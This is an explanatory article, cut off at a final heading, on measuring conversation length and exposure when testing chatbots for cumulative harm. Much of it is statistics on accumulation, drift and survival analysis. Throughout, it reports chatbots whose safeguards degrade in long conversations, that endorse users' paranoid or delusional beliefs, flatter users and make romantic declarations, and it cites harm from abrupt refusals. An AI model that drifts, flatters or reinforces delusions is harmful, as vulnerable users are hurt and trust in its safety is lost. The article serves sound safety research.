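# Conversation length as a measure of exposure in testing chatbots for cumulative harm

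## Why length of use became a question for chatbot safety

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most chatbots in use today, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on a large language model, which has learned from huge quantities of text to produce fitting replies. Companies and researchers usually test these models for safety by sending one or a few worrying messages and grading the reply. Since 2025, however, families, journalists and clinicians have described people who came to harm after weeks or months of talking to a chatbot, including some who developed delusions and some who died by suicide. Researchers can learn little from one graded reply about the third month of daily use, so they have begun to ask whether the amount of use itself matters, as the dose of a drug does.

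### Turns, sessions and doses

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. Researchers count both turns and messages, and a conversation has about twice as many messages as turns. A session is one unbroken period of conversation between a person and a chatbot.

The context is the text from which a model computes its next reply, including the user's new message and the conversation so far. The earlier conversation is a single exchange at the second turn but can be as long as a book by the two-hundredth, and the model wrote much of it. A long conversation therefore changes the model's input but not the model itself. Memory is anything a chatbot product carries from one session into a later one, such as a stored note that the user sleeps badly. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, distinguish both from retraining, which changes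 the model's parameters. They do not assume that a chatbot is retrained on each conversation.

Exposure means how much a person has used a chatbot, or how much prior conversation a model has in its context, on a stated scale such as 50 turns or six hours a week. A dose is a measured amount of exposure. The idea comes from the study of drugs and hazards. For example, one glass of wine has little effect on most adults, but a bottle has a considerable effect. A dose-response curve plots the amount against the size or probability of an outcome, such as slower reactions tonight or liver disease in twenty years. The curve may stay flat at first and then rise.

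Alcohol also shows that a total leaves out important information. Spirits are stronger than beer, so intake depends on the strength of the drinks as well as their number. Ten drinks in one evening give the same total as one drink a week for ten weeks. Some of last night's alcohol may still be in the blood this morning, and the same amount affects a heavy adult and a slight teenager differently. Each of these factors has a counterpart in chatbot use, but there is no agreed way to measure them. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that epidemiology lacks a framework for measuring exposure to AI, and borrows one from environmental epidemiology. It separates personal exposure, meaning direct and voluntary use of AI tools such as chatbots, from ambient exposure, such as the algorithms that select what people see whether they choose it or not.

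A chatbot differs from alcohol in that its replies may get better or worse as a conversation goes on, whereas the last glass from a bottle is as strong as the first. This change in the model's behaviour per reply is usually called drift. The user's state may also change as the conversation gets longer, and either change can happen without the other. A model might reply at turn 300 exactly as it did at turn 3 while the user has stopped sleeping, or it might start to agree with everything while the user is unaffected and closes the window. The two changes can also reinforce each other, since what a person types next depends partly on what the chatbot has just written.

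Researchers can measure a chatbot's behaviour from its replies, but to learn about its effects on a person they have to ask or observe that person. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a paper from Microsoft, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure only the chatbot. Their software looks for eight behaviours, including claiming to be conscious and presenting itself as better than human company. They chose this approach because harm depends on circumstances that a company's logs do not contain, and they warn against treating any single detection as evidence that someone has been hurt.

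### The reported cases and OpenAI's admission

Long conversations were already a concern in 2023, when Microsoft capped the length of chats with its Bing chatbot after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. In 2025, people reported more serious harm.

The best-known case is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, who sued OpenAI for wrongful death, described an exchange with ChatGPT that lasted months (Fortune, 2025). In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding his anxiety to it by late autumn. They say his use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. OpenAI contests these allegations. Other cases involved use on a similar scale. A 56-year-old former technology worker killed his mother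 and himself in August 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to endorse his paranoid beliefs. Allan Brooks spent nearly a month under the delusion that the fate of the world was in his hands. His transcripts run to more than a million words, according to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

These accounts measure use in chats per day, in months and in words, so they are hard to compare even roughly. They also come only from people who were harmed. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) reports a median duration of use of 12 months across 185 reports of harm, but without the same figure for users who came to no harm, we cannot tell whether longer use is more dangerous.

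The firmest early evidence about the model's side of the problem came from OpenAI. On 26 August 2025, in the same week as the news of the Raine lawsuit, the company published *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement on how ChatGPT handles people in distress. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and can be less reliable in long ones, because as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI also said it was researching ways to keep ChatGPT's behaviour sound across several conversations, so that a warning sign in one chat would still count in the next.

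OpenAI's admission was important but vague. The company gave no failure rate and no length at which problems begin. Its example combined many messages with a long period of time, although either can occur without the other. OpenAI also discussed only drift in the model and did not address whether long use changes the person.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* described a new set of long test conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations. A graph in the announcement compared two versions of GPT-5 on requests for self-harm instructions. The August version gave fewer acceptable replies as the number of earlier messages increased, while the October version was much steadier. If that is right, the effect of length depends on the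 model version, and a curve measured on one release may be wrong for the next.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) went further and described risk that becomes clear only over time, within one conversation or across several. It introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In long single conversations, OpenAI reported, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm scenarios and by 16% in scenarios about harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret because a relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 40 safe replies in a hundred to 60, or from 60 to 90. They do show that a leading developer now considers the length and history of a conversation worth testing in their own right.

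### The argument for judging whole dialogues

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026, *JMIR Mental Health*), written by psychiatrists and AI researchers mostly in London, makes the fullest case against short tests. It starts from the clinical observation that people can deteriorate without the chatbot ever producing a sentence that a safety test would flag. They use the chatbot compulsively, sleep badly and withdraw from other people, and their attention narrows to the conversation. Morrin and colleagues suggest that examining only the chatbot's output may be like aiming alcohol programmes only at people who already have visible jaundice.

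They object that many existing tests grade a single reply, and that even those with several turns often grade only the last one. In earlier multi-turn research that they cite, behaviours such as expressions of empathy and talk of a "relationship" usually first appeared after the second turn and then snowballed, so grading only the last reply misses when the behaviour began. Newer methods tend to use five turns, which is long enough to catch some late-appearing behaviour and short enough for people to label the results and for a laboratory to afford. The longer tests they describe run to 10, 12 or 40 turns, but harmful spirals, they write, often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

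So they propose assessing each dialogue as a whole. A test would report, turn by turn, when a risky behaviour first appears, whether it persists, and whether the chatbot challenges a false belief. One measure, borrowed from medical outcome studies, is the typical number of turns before the first high-risk sign.

They consider short tests essential for acute dangers, but think developers should calibrate the scores from a five-turn test against the "dose and dynamics" that matter for users, by occasionally running longer sessions or by analysing complete real transcripts. Developers might, for example, put several models through the same scenario for five turns and again for three hundred. If the models that do well in the short version also do well in the long one, developers can use the short test in place of the long one, but if the order changes, a good five-turn score is no evidence about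 sustained use.

Even a complete transcript would not be enough to establish a user's mental state, because users in very different states can write similar things. Morrin and colleagues note that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say least. They therefore want researchers to ask users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider contrary evidence, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, and later to find out how they slept. They also want clinicians to collect suspected cases systematically and, with consent, link transcripts to health records.

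The paper is a viewpoint with no new experiment. Its evidence for a gradual build-up comes from published cases and other groups' tests, and it uses the word "dose" without specifying a unit. Still, the gap it identifies between five turns and several hundred is real and can be measured.

Four months later a second group, researchers at Google with co-authors at Cornell and Stanford, made a related but broader appeal. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls on the field of language technology to move from grading single texts to measuring how people change. It defines longitudinal effects as impacts that become more pronounced, or only appear, as the period of interaction lengthens. The four kinds are mental illness, social and emotional effects such as loneliness, cognitive effects such as losing a skill the person no longer practises, and changes in belief.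 A chatbot that never discusses self-harm could still have such effects, and a test built around crises would not detect them.

Their most useful example is a hypothetical user who raises signs of poor mental health ten times. Within one conversation, this may reflect curiosity or an exploratory discussion, but the same ten signals spread over ten weekly sessions may point to a more serious pattern, even though the amount of text is similar. This is the reverse of alcohol, where the same amount is usually more alarming when consumed over a shorter time. A count of turns therefore cannot fully measure the dose, and a model that tracks only the volume of text may respond the same way in both cases.

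Mitchell and colleagues want new measures of how people change, collections of conversations that span long periods, and training methods that use both. They acknowledge that controlled trials usually last only weeks and lose participants along the way. Private companies hold most logs of ordinary use, and these logs can show associations but not causes. Testing with simulated users avoids harming real people, but the simulations tend to become unrealistic over long periods.

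### Length as a stand-in for something else

A serious objection to treating conversation length as a dose is that harm may depend on what the chatbot says and to whom, with length only correlated with it. Li and colleagues raise this objection, though they also want safety research to follow people over time. They observe that long use can help someone learn or cope, so the question is whether the course of an interaction makes a specified bad outcome more likely, "not whether an interaction is long". They cite social media research in which more use was associated with better mood for some adolescents, worse mood for others, and little difference for the rest. They add that limiting conversation length would not address several of the mechanisms that worry them.

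The steep rise in Raine's use of ChatGPT has more than one possible explanation. His parents attribute it to a change in OpenAI's instructions to the model in February 2025. OpenAI replied in court that, by his own account, he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). On that account, growing distress could have increased his use (reverse causation). A third factor, such as isolation, could also have increased both (confounding). Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They found more romantic declarations in longer conversations, but could not tell whether the declarations prolonged the conversations or resulted from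 them.

Which account is right affects whether limiting use would help. Hours spent in a pub predict liver disease fairly well, so a doctor might sensibly ask about them, but closing the pub an hour earlier helps only the customers who then drink less. If length of chatbot use is likewise only a stand-in for the cause of harm, it could still help identify people at risk, but a time limit might not help them.

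If the objection is right and length has no effect of its own, a model should handle the same message equally well after ten turns of harmless conversation and after two hundred. People randomly assigned to use a chatbot more should also fare no worse than those assigned to use it less. To check these predictions, researchers first need an agreed unit of exposure and a defined harm. They then need tests that lengthen the conversation while holding its content steady, and finally trials that control how much people use the chatbot. In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes. But as Li and colleagues note, the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so the result cannot show that the extra use was the cause.

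## Choosing what to count as exposure

The choice of measure can change which of two people looks like the heavier user. Ordinary chatbot logs offer at least six measures. One is based on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one.

| Measure | Harm it might track | How logs record it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
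| Turns in a conversation | Worse replies late in a chat; a false belief that builds up step by step | Number of user messages | A one-word turn counts as much as a long confession |
| Tokens in context | Safeguards that weaken as the model's input grows | Token count at each reply | One long pasted text can use up the whole scale |
| Active minutes | Lost sleep and less time with other people | Estimate from the time between messages | Idle time looks like reading time |
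| Longest session | A crisis within a single night | Longest run of messages without a long pause | The result depends on how long a pause ends a session |
| Days of use | Dependence, or loss of an unpractised skill | Number of dates with a message | One question counts as much as six hours of talk |
| Total messages | The chance of meeting at least one harmful reply | Sum over the account | Timing disappears, and so do deleted chats |

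### Turns and tokens

Tokens are the natural scale for testing whether replies get worse as the context grows, but they are a poor measure of what the user has experienced. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) examines conversations with a model that had an 8,192-token limit. Most started with few tokens and ended after 15 to 20 exchanges, but some reached the limit with the first message, perhaps because the user wanted a summary or a check of some code. A person who pastes in a contract that long would have the highest possible exposure in tokens before the chatbot replies.

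Counting turns avoids this problem, but the count depends on how a product divides its conversations. The platform in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment with a chatbot, gave each user only one thread, so the thread's length covered the user's whole history. ChatGPT users can open new threads, and ten short ones may amount to as much use as one long one. The count also depends on whether consecutive messages from one sender are merged. The experiment merged them, so a thought typed as three short messages added one turn, when it could otherwise have added three.

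### Minutes, sessions and days

Time matters most for harms such as lost sleep, but a text log records only when each message was sent, not whether the user spent the next ten minutes reading the reply or doing something else. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a rule to estimate minutes of use. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the whole gap, and if it took longer, they counted 15 seconds. A two-minute pause therefore added less time than a 50-second one. When they checked the rule against voice conversations, whose true length they knew, its estimates broadly followed real use but tended to be too low.

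They still preferred estimated minutes to a count of messages. People who type may put several questions into one message, while people who speak may ask them one at a time, so message counts would make voice users look more exposed for the same conversation. The length of the chatbot's replies is no substitute for minutes either, because it poorly predicted how long users took to respond in *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations with several chatbots.

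A session needs a rule for when it ends, because some pauses within a single conversation last for days. The one-thread experiment started a new session after 30 minutes of silence. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which follows ChatGPT use through the browsing records of US households, set the limit at one hour. A 15-minute limit would have given 9.8% more sessions and a two-hour limit 4.4% fewer, so the number of sessions is fairly stable across these limits.

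The length of the longest session is more sensitive to how long a break must be to end a session. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot for three hours, stops for 45 minutes to eat and then talks for three more. The longest session is three hours if a 30-minute break ends a session, but nearly seven if the break must last an hour.

All these counts assume that one log belongs to one person. The household records cover only desktop computers and identify the machine, so they miss phones and merge people who share a computer. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, linking conversations through account logins and cookies. For WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they had only scrambled internet addresses. A whole office can share one address, and one person can appear under several. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped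 3,099 addresses that looked shared, which removed 677,000 conversations. Deleted chats are also missing, which is a particular problem when people donate their own histories, because they may have deleted the conversations that embarrassed or frightened them.

Some companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, message users unprompted. In the logs of ten users of such apps in *RealCompanion* (2026), the companion sent the first message on 217 of 430 active days. Those messages are part of the user's exposure, but anyone who treats total exposure as a sign of compulsive use will overestimate how compulsively the person uses the app.

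### How much people use chatbots

Most conversations are short. Hicke and Tomlinson's random sample of 175,061 Copilot conversations from April to September 2024 contained 796,838 messages, an average of between two and three turns per conversation. In the one-thread experiment, the average session had about 6.3 turns and lasted just under seven minutes. The US household records for July 2025 contain 184,030 messages from 6,056 logged-in ChatGPT users, or about 30 per user that month, but they undercount messages from anyone who also used ChatGPT on a phone.

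Companion apps attract heavier use. The ten people in *RealCompanion* and their companions exchanged about 63 messages per active day. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses transcripts donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. The Replika transcripts have a mean length of 564 turns, but a few very long ones account for much of that mean, so it does not describe a typical user. People who donate their chats may not be typical either.

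Use is heavily skewed on general-purpose chatbots too. The number of days on which people used Copilot follows a power law with an exponential cutoff. A great many people used it on only a few days, while a long tail of people used it on many, and the tail thins out faster at its far end. To study the tail, Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a group with 50 or more.

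They found that people who were active on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each. Because these three measures rise together, it is hard to tell from ordinary logs which of them matters.

The heavy users' early conversations also differed from those of light users, and the differences between the two groups were about ten times as large as the changes in individual users over time. Heavy exposure thus partly reflects who someone is, which can confound comparisons between heavy and light users. The finding comes from 2024 data and from averages, which can hide people who change in opposite directions. They could easily hide a user whose activity climbed as steeply as Raine's.

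A rise in total traffic is also a poor guide to exposure per person. In the US household records, ChatGPT sessions per active household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025, but about two thirds of the growth came from more households using ChatGPT at all.

Trials cover only the low end of the range of exposure. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65, or about 13 hours over the study. The use alleged in the Raine case, more than 300 chats a day, is almost certainly far outside that range. A curve fitted to the trial data would have to be extrapolated a long way to cover the people whose cases prompted the concern.

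### Intensity and duration

Duration is how long someone uses a chatbot. Intensity is how strongly the chatbot shows a given property per unit of use, such as how much flattery an average reply contains. Ten minutes with a chatbot that praises every idea may affect a user more than an hour with one that praises none. Counts of turns and minutes don't measure intensity, so researchers have to score the replies or set the intensity themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did with relationship-seeking behaviour in a four-week trial.

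Toxicologists face the same question with poisonous gases, where concentration plays the part of intensity. The traditional answer is Haber's rule, named after the chemist Fritz Haber:

C × t = k

Here C is the concentration, t is the length of exposure and k is a constant for a given effect. If the rule holds, one hour at 100 parts per million does the same damage as two hours at 50.

It often fails. As the National Research Council's *Standing Operating Procedures for Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Hazardous Chemicals* (2001) explains, the rule may hold when the effect depends equally on concentration and duration. The more general form is

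Cⁿ × t = k

In a study of about 20 chemicals, n ranged from 0.8 to 3.5. With an n of 3, doubling the concentration has the same effect as multiplying the time by eight, so short peaks are the main danger. With an n below 1, long exposure is worse than Haber's rule predicts. For example, the concentration of dimethylhydrazine that killed half the dogs in an experiment was 22,300 parts per million over five minutes and 981 over an hour. From the five-minute figure, Haber's rule would have predicted about 1,860 for an hour.

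How quickly the body clears a substance and repairs damage explains much of the variation. When clearance is fast, the level in the blood soon stops rising and extra hours add little. When clearance or repair is slow, harm builds up with longer exposure. People may likewise recover between conversations, for example by sleeping or talking to a friend who disagrees with the chatbot, and they may recover faster from a bad mood than from a false belief. Even for one chemical, n can differ between harms, and there is no reason to expect a single n for chatbots.

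Flattery also lacks a natural scale. A gas at 100 parts per million is twice as concentrated as one at 50, but a reply that a judge model scores 8 out of 10 for flattery is not necessarily twice as flattering as one that scores 4. Multiplying such scores by minutes gives a number with no clear meaning.

Researchers can still test how intensity and duration trade off. *Time-to-death approach to reveal chronic and cumulative toxicity of a fungicide* describes how to do this with honeybees. If halving the dose doubles the time until a given share of the bees has died, Haber's rule holds. If the time less than doubles, the harm builds up faster than the total dose. The standard ten-day test had missed this kind of toxicity in the fungicide. A similar chatbot test could run a model at several levels of flattery with simulated users and record how many turns pass before a chosen failure occurs.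 If halving the flattery doubles the number of turns, total flattery is a reasonable measure of exposure for that failure.

### Giving older use less weight

Haber's rule does not account for gaps between exposures, but people who use a chatbot over weeks or months spend most of that time away from it. Mitchell and colleagues draw a comparison with fiction, where the length of a novel's text is different from the time that passes in the story. Tokens and turns measure the length of the text in a conversation, not how much time passes in the user's life.

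Weighted cumulative exposure takes account of both amount and timing. It adds up past use after multiplying each day's amount by a weight that depends on how long ago it was:

WCE(t) = Σ w(t−u)·x(u)

In this formula, x(u) is the amount of use on day u, t is the day of interest, and w(t−u) is the weight for use t−u days earlier. The sum covers all days up to t, or a chosen window. Several simpler measures are special cases. If every weight is 1, the result is total use, and if the weight is 1 for the last seven days and 0 before that, it is last week's use. The highest daily use is not a special case, because no fixed set of weights always gives the maximum.

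Suppose user A sends 300 messages on each of days 1 and 2 and then stops, while user B sends 20 a day for 30 days. Each message counts in full on the day it is sent, and its weight halves every seven days. On day 30, A's messages are 29 and 28 days old, with weights of about 0.057 and 0.063, so A scores about 36. B scores about 201.

| Measure | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Total messages by day 30 | 600 | 600 |
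| Highest daily use | 300 | 20 |
| Days of use | 2 | 30 |
| Weighted exposure on day 2 (7-day half-life) | 572 | 38 |
| Weighted exposure on day 15 (7-day half-life) | 158 | 164 |
| Weighted exposure on day 30 (7-day half-life) | 36 | 201 |
| Weighted exposure on day 30 (90-day half-life) | 482 | 538 |

The two users have equal totals, but A has a much higher daily peak. A's weighted exposure is higher for the first two weeks, and B's is higher from day 15. If the harm is a crisis after two nights without sleep, A is the user to worry about, and the peak or the score on day 2 is the right measure. If the harm is dependence that grows with habit, B's score on day 30 is more relevant. With a half-life of 90 days, A's old messages still count for a lot, and the two users' scores are almost equal.

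Researchers can set the weights in advance or estimate them from data. *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology* (Kelly, Salter and Pratt, 2023) reviews how drug researchers have done both. Early work set the weights from a drug's half-life, the time in which the amount in the body falls by half. Later studies estimated the weights from data with splines, which are smooth curves made by joining short pieces. For flurazepam, a sleeping drug with a half-life of 40 to 100 hours, researchers looked at the risk of falls over a 30-day window and found that doses more than ten days old made no difference. For steroid tablets in people with rheumatoid arthritis, recent doses had the largest effect on infection risk, but doses from up to two and a half years earlier also affected it.

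Estimated weights have a better record than weights set in advance. In the two studies that set weights in advance, the weighted models fitted the data worse than conventional models. Eleven studies compared models with estimated weights to conventional models, and the weighted models fitted better in ten and equally well in one. However, the method's developers took part in more than half of the studies that estimated weights. The estimates also become unreliable for the distant past, where data are sparse, and when the link between exposure and outcome is weak. Some estimated weights are negative, which can mean that recent use protects people or that stopping causes harm. With chatbots, a negative weight for last night's conversation might mean that the conversation comforted the user.

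No laboratory can measure how quickly a conversation's effect on a person fades, so the seven days in the example are an assumption. Product memory complicates the choice, because a stored note may prolong an old conversation's effect for months. It is sensible to calculate the result with several half-lives and publish the weights, much as Kelly and colleagues recommend for drugs. Even perfect weights cannot make up for an incomplete log, however. *Time-varying associations between an exposure history and a subsequent health outcome* defines the weighted sum over a person's true exposure, but a chatbot company sees only the part that took place on its own product.

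### Coding and confiding

All of these measures count turns as if they were much alike. Every milligram of a drug is the same, but an hour of fixing code is very different from an hour of confiding in a chatbot late at night. If only the confiding can cause harm, a measure of total use will mostly count irrelevant conversation.

Usage logs partly support this objection. Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers for emotional content on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. The typical user triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations, while a few users triggered them in more than half. Among Copilot users active on up to ten days, programming made up 5.1% of conversations and small talk 2.4%. Among those active on 26 or more days, programming made up about 8.9% and small talk 1.5%. A ranking by total turns would therefore put many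 programmers near the top.

Researchers can count each type of conversation separately, just as a doctor asks about cigarettes and alcohol separately. Each type then has its own daily amount and weights, and researchers can use the data to test whether an hour of coding has any effect.

It is risky to decide in advance that only confiding in a chatbot counts as exposure. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones such as how history shaped technology, or topics of their own choice. With time of use held equal, the personal group was slightly lonelier at the end than the free-choice group but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Longer daily use was associated with greater dependence, and this link was stronger in the impersonal group than in the free-choice group. This is surprising, though the link, like the trial's other findings on amount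 of use, may not be causal.

Counting by type requires sorting the conversations, which at this scale means using a language model. Hicke and Tomlinson based their sorting instructions on an earlier set, for which a model's agreement with human labels was 0.57 for the user's purpose and 0.70 for the subject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is better to label each turn than each conversation, because someone may ask for help with an essay and end up talking about panic attacks. The standard software for weighted exposure handles one exposure at a time and does not allow for people who switch drugs, which is roughly what a user does by moving from one type of conversation to another.

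If long use itself leads people from homework to confiding, as the Raine complaint alleges, then comparing only people who confide the same amount would remove part of the effect of long use, because the extra confiding is one of the ways long use does harm. To estimate the whole effect, a researcher should keep the total as the main measure and use the separate counts to learn how the effect arises.

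## Choosing what to count as harm, and how risk adds up over turns

A dose-response curve needs an outcome as well as a measure of exposure. Researchers can count the chatbot's unsafe replies, changes in the user, or clinical events such as hospital admissions. A result for one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others.

### Unsafe replies, changes in people and clinical events

Unsafe replies are the easiest harm to count, because researchers can generate and grade thousands of them without exposing anyone to them, but they still need a written definition. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* defines the opposite case, replies that discourage self-harm. Refusing to describe a method counts, but drafting a poem for the user to send to someone else does not. Comforting a user after a relapse doesn't count either, because a relapse is not clearly self-harm.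 Since the definition describes a good reply, the failure is the lack of one, which matters only when the user has shown some sign of risk.

A low count of unsafe replies does not show that users are well. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything emotional would score almost perfectly, but Morrin and colleagues suspect that abrupt refusals can do harm. Their evidence comes from psychotherapy and crisis lines, where people often improve while they stay in contact and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement. Conversely, a user may soon forget a flattering reply that a test would count as unsafe. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) warn that a good score on *DelusionEval*, their test built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm, is not evidence of clinical safety.

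Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure changes in people. Mitchell and colleagues point to established scales for loneliness, social contact and compulsive chatbot use, and psychiatry and sleep research have others.

| Change | Questionnaire | What people report |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Peters Delusions Inventory | Which unusual beliefs they hold, how firmly, how often they think about them and how distressing they are |
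| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they feel alone, left out or short of companionship |
| Social contact | Lubben Social Network Scale | How many relatives and friends they hear from, confide in and could ask for help |
| Dependence | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Whether their use has become compulsive or excessive |
| Sleep | Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index | Their bedtimes, hours of sleep and sleep problems over the past month |

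A questionnaire should cover the same period as the exposure. A monthly sleep score would barely change after one night spent talking to a chatbot, so a single question the next morning would be more useful. Some researchers avoid questionnaires by estimating such scores from what users write, but Mitchell and colleagues consider these weak approximations.

Clinical events matter most. The health records that Morrin and colleagues want to link to transcripts would show admissions, medication changes, self-harm and uses of mental health law. But these events are rare. If one user in 10,000 had one each year, the expected number in a four-week trial of 1,000 people would be 0.008. Trials therefore have to rely on questionnaires about outcomes such as dependence and loneliness, although researchers don't yet know how well a rise in either predicts an admission among chatbot users.

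### Accumulation and drift

Suppose that each reply has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one unsafe reply among n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the risk per reply. The total risk grows with every reply even though the model never gets worse. This is accumulation. Drift is a change in p itself. The last column of the table adds drift, with p rising by 0.01 percentage points per reply, so that it is about 1.5% at the hundredth.

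| Replies | Any failure, constant risk | Any failure, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 400 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

A ten-turn test has little chance of detecting this drift. To tell the two models apart reliably, researchers would need about 40,000 ten-turn conversations with each, but only about 70 conversations of 100 turns.

Whether the model drifts also affects which remedies work. Splitting one conversation of 100 turns into ten of ten turns leaves the risk at 39% if there is no drift, because the risk accumulates over the same number of turns. If the model drifts and each new conversation resets the drift, the same split lowers the risk from 63% to 42%. A safer model would reduce the risk in both cases.

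### Why failures cluster

The formula assumes that replies fail independently, which is unlikely in a real conversation. The model's earlier replies are part of its context, so one bad answer can influence the next. A user who gets agreement may ask for more, and some subjects are riskier than others from the start.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) put eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a user becomes increasingly delusional, and checked six replies in each for advice to seek help. The models gave this advice in 37% of the replies. If each reply had an independent 37% chance of including it, about 6% of the conversations would have contained none. Using each model's own average instead raises the expected share to about 15%. The actual share was 40% (51 of 128 conversations), so the replies without advice were clustered in certain conversations.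 Much of this clustering probably comes from the subject, since the models gave the advice more often when the script involved suicide or medical neglect than when it involved financial ruin or isolation.

Clustering can greatly reduce the share of conversations with any failure. Suppose that 10% of conversations have a 5% risk per reply and the rest have none. The average risk is still 0.5%, and the expected number of unsafe replies is unchanged. After 100 replies, about 10% of conversations contain a failure, with about five failures each. Under independence, 39% would contain at least one. A company that applied the average risk to every conversation would overestimate how many users see an unsafe reply and underestimate how many each of those users sees.

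Clustering also makes results less certain than they appear. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analysed 202 conversations by four users. On a cautious estimate, 500 turns from one conversation can carry only as much information as 15 independent turns, if the measure changes slowly enough. Of the associations that passed an ordinary statistical test, 46% failed once the analysis allowed for dependence between turns. One user supplied 79% of the data, so the 46% figure may not apply elsewhere, but researchers should still calculate their margins of error by resampling whole conversations instead of single turns.

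### Turns until the first failure

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can also describe how long a conversation lasts before its first unsafe reply. The hazard h(t) is the chance of a first failure at turn t, given that there has been none before. The survival curve S(t) is the share of conversations still free of failure after turn t:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

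If the risk of failure is the same at every reply, the share of conversations that have not yet failed halves after a fixed number of replies. At a risk of 0.5% per reply, this half-life is about 138 replies. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explains this kind of half-life for models that carry out long tasks.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied this approach to conversations in which nine models answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight attempts to change their answers. Conversations with no wrong answer by the eighth attempt were "right-censored", meaning that any failure would have come after the observation ended. The effect of a sudden change in the user's wording varied across turns, so a single ratio, such as "twice the hazard", can mislead.

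Real conversations vary in length. Suppose researchers follow 100 of them. Five fail in the first ten turns, and another 45 end without a failure at turn 10. Of the 50 that continue, five fail in the next ten turns. If the researchers count the 45 short conversations as safe, the failure rate by turn 20 is 10%. If they discard those conversations, the rate is 10 out of 55, or 18%. The Kaplan-Meier method keeps each conversation in the calculation for as long as it lasts. Here it gives 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%.

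This figure is right only if the conversations that ended early would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the others. That assumption is reasonable when a researcher fixes the lengths in advance, but in ordinary use, someone may leave because a reply disturbed them or because they have gone to act on it. Researchers cannot rule this out from the data, but they can report the extremes. The rate is 10% if none of the 45 would have failed by turn 20, and 55% if all of them would have.

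Sometimes the end of a conversation is the failure. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tests how well models follow instructions, and it stops a conversation when the user, simulated by a language model, runs out of patience. For the best models, half the conversations had ended this way by about turn 15. Treating those endings as censored would leave out the failures the test measures.

The hazard across all conversations can fall even when each conversation's own risk stays the same. In the example where 10% of conversations carry all the risk, it falls from 0.5% at the first reply to 0.19% at the twenty-first because the risky conversations fail early and leave the count. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this for tasks of different lengths. Zhao shows that the falling curves in earlier analyses could come from tasks whose individual hazards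 are constant or even rising. Analysts had concluded from those curves that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Running each scenario twice helps show whether some scenarios are riskier than others. In the same example, 90% of single runs reach turn 100 safely. If all scenarios were equally risky, both runs would be safe in 81% of scenarios, but both are safe in 90%, so the risk must differ between scenarios. To learn how the hazard changes within a scenario, researchers must also assume that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. That assumption failed in Zhao's own experiments, where two models did worse on the same steps when the task was twice as long. Chatbot tests have a similar problem if a ten-turn script reaches a crisis faster than a 100-turn script does.

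### Four ways to report one test

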